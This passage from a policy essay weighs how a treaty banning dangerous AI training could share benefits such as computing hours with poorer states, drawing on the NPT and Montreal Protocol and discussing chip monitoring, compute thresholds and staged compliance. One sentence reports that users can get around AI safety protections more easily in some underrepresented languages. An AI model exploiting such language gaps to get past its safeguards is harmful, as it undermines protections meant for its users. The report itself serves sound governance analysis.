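The benefit can also lose its value quickly. Access to a particular model may be worth a great deal when a treaty opens for signature and little two years later, when free models do the same work. The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear explosions became worthless in much the same way. Promising a share of computing capacity instead of a named product reduces that risk. Computing time also expires if unused, whereas a fund can carry unspent money into its next budget. A recipient that needs a year to train staff would lose that year's hours unless the clause let it claim them later.

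Delivering the hours also does not guarantee results. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a November 2026 brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which finds that access to AI does not in itself ensure that countries benefit. Systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A payer could therefore deliver every hour it owed to a country whose farmers cannot use the resulting software.

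The Montreal formula of "agreed incremental costs" has no obvious equivalent for AI. A refrigerator manufacturer could compare the prices of two production lines, but a country that never planned a large training run has nothing to convert. It gives up a share in whatever more powerful AI might have brought, which nobody can price. Some compliance costs can be priced, however. Under the superintelligence draft, parties would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. A treaty could promise to pay all agreed costs of that work, including inspectors' access and customs checks. The promise would be narrow, but an expert panel could estimate its cost in advance.

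The most serious difference is that the donor may regard the benefit as dangerous, which was not a concern when poor countries received CFC-free refrigerators. In the redraft, each recipient has 250 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which their treaty bans training. At the same efficiency, 250 would take about 47 days. A recipient could therefore use one year's benefit to train well past the limit it had accepted in exchange. Supplying computing time only on monitored chips would address much of this risk, and donors could also restrict its use to running existing models. But that restriction would exclude recipients that want to train their own models, and they might see it as another export control.

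American policy makes generous terms even harder to agree on. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States could easily raise the same objection to a committee that decides who may use American computers.

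### Whether a first treaty can leave benefits vague

The clear advantage of a vague clause is that governments can agree on it quickly. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread and verification will become impractical. They expect most states to join once those states understand the danger and the United States and China are leading, with access to AI infrastructure as a further incentive and sanctions if needed. If they are right, a more detailed clause would not be worth a year of negotiating over computing hours. Even a mildly worded clause could deter states from signing, as a commenter on the compute-cap draft feared its benefit clause might. Insisting on detail can also delay a treaty, as with the Pandemic Agreement, which cannot open for signature until governments agree on its benefit-sharing annex.

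*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists realising and distributing AI's benefits among the tasks for a convention. Framework conventions usually state general duties and leave the details to later agreements. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could prepare such details, and it next meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Magliveras points out that the UN is not discussing a treaty.

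In past treaties, vague promises of benefits improved only while an important country had yet to join. India and China obtained the Multilateral Fund because they had not yet joined the Montreal Protocol. The NPT's developing members had already joined, and they gained little on peaceful uses even when the treaty came up for extension in 1995. Most countries would have less leverage over an AI treaty than India had over the Montreal Protocol, because they have few advanced chips to withhold from inspection. If they signed a treaty with a vague benefit clause, they would probably not get a more specific one later.

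A compromise would be to ban dangerous training at once for everyone and stage the rest. States providing benefits would have 18 months to adopt a benefit annex, and recipients would not have to move their smaller chip clusters into declared facilities until the first computing time arrived. Neither side would complete its part long before the other, as with the matched transfers of warheads and fuel in Ukraine. But some clusters would stay outside monitored facilities for longer, and Scher and colleagues caution that staging gives states more opportunities to hide chips.
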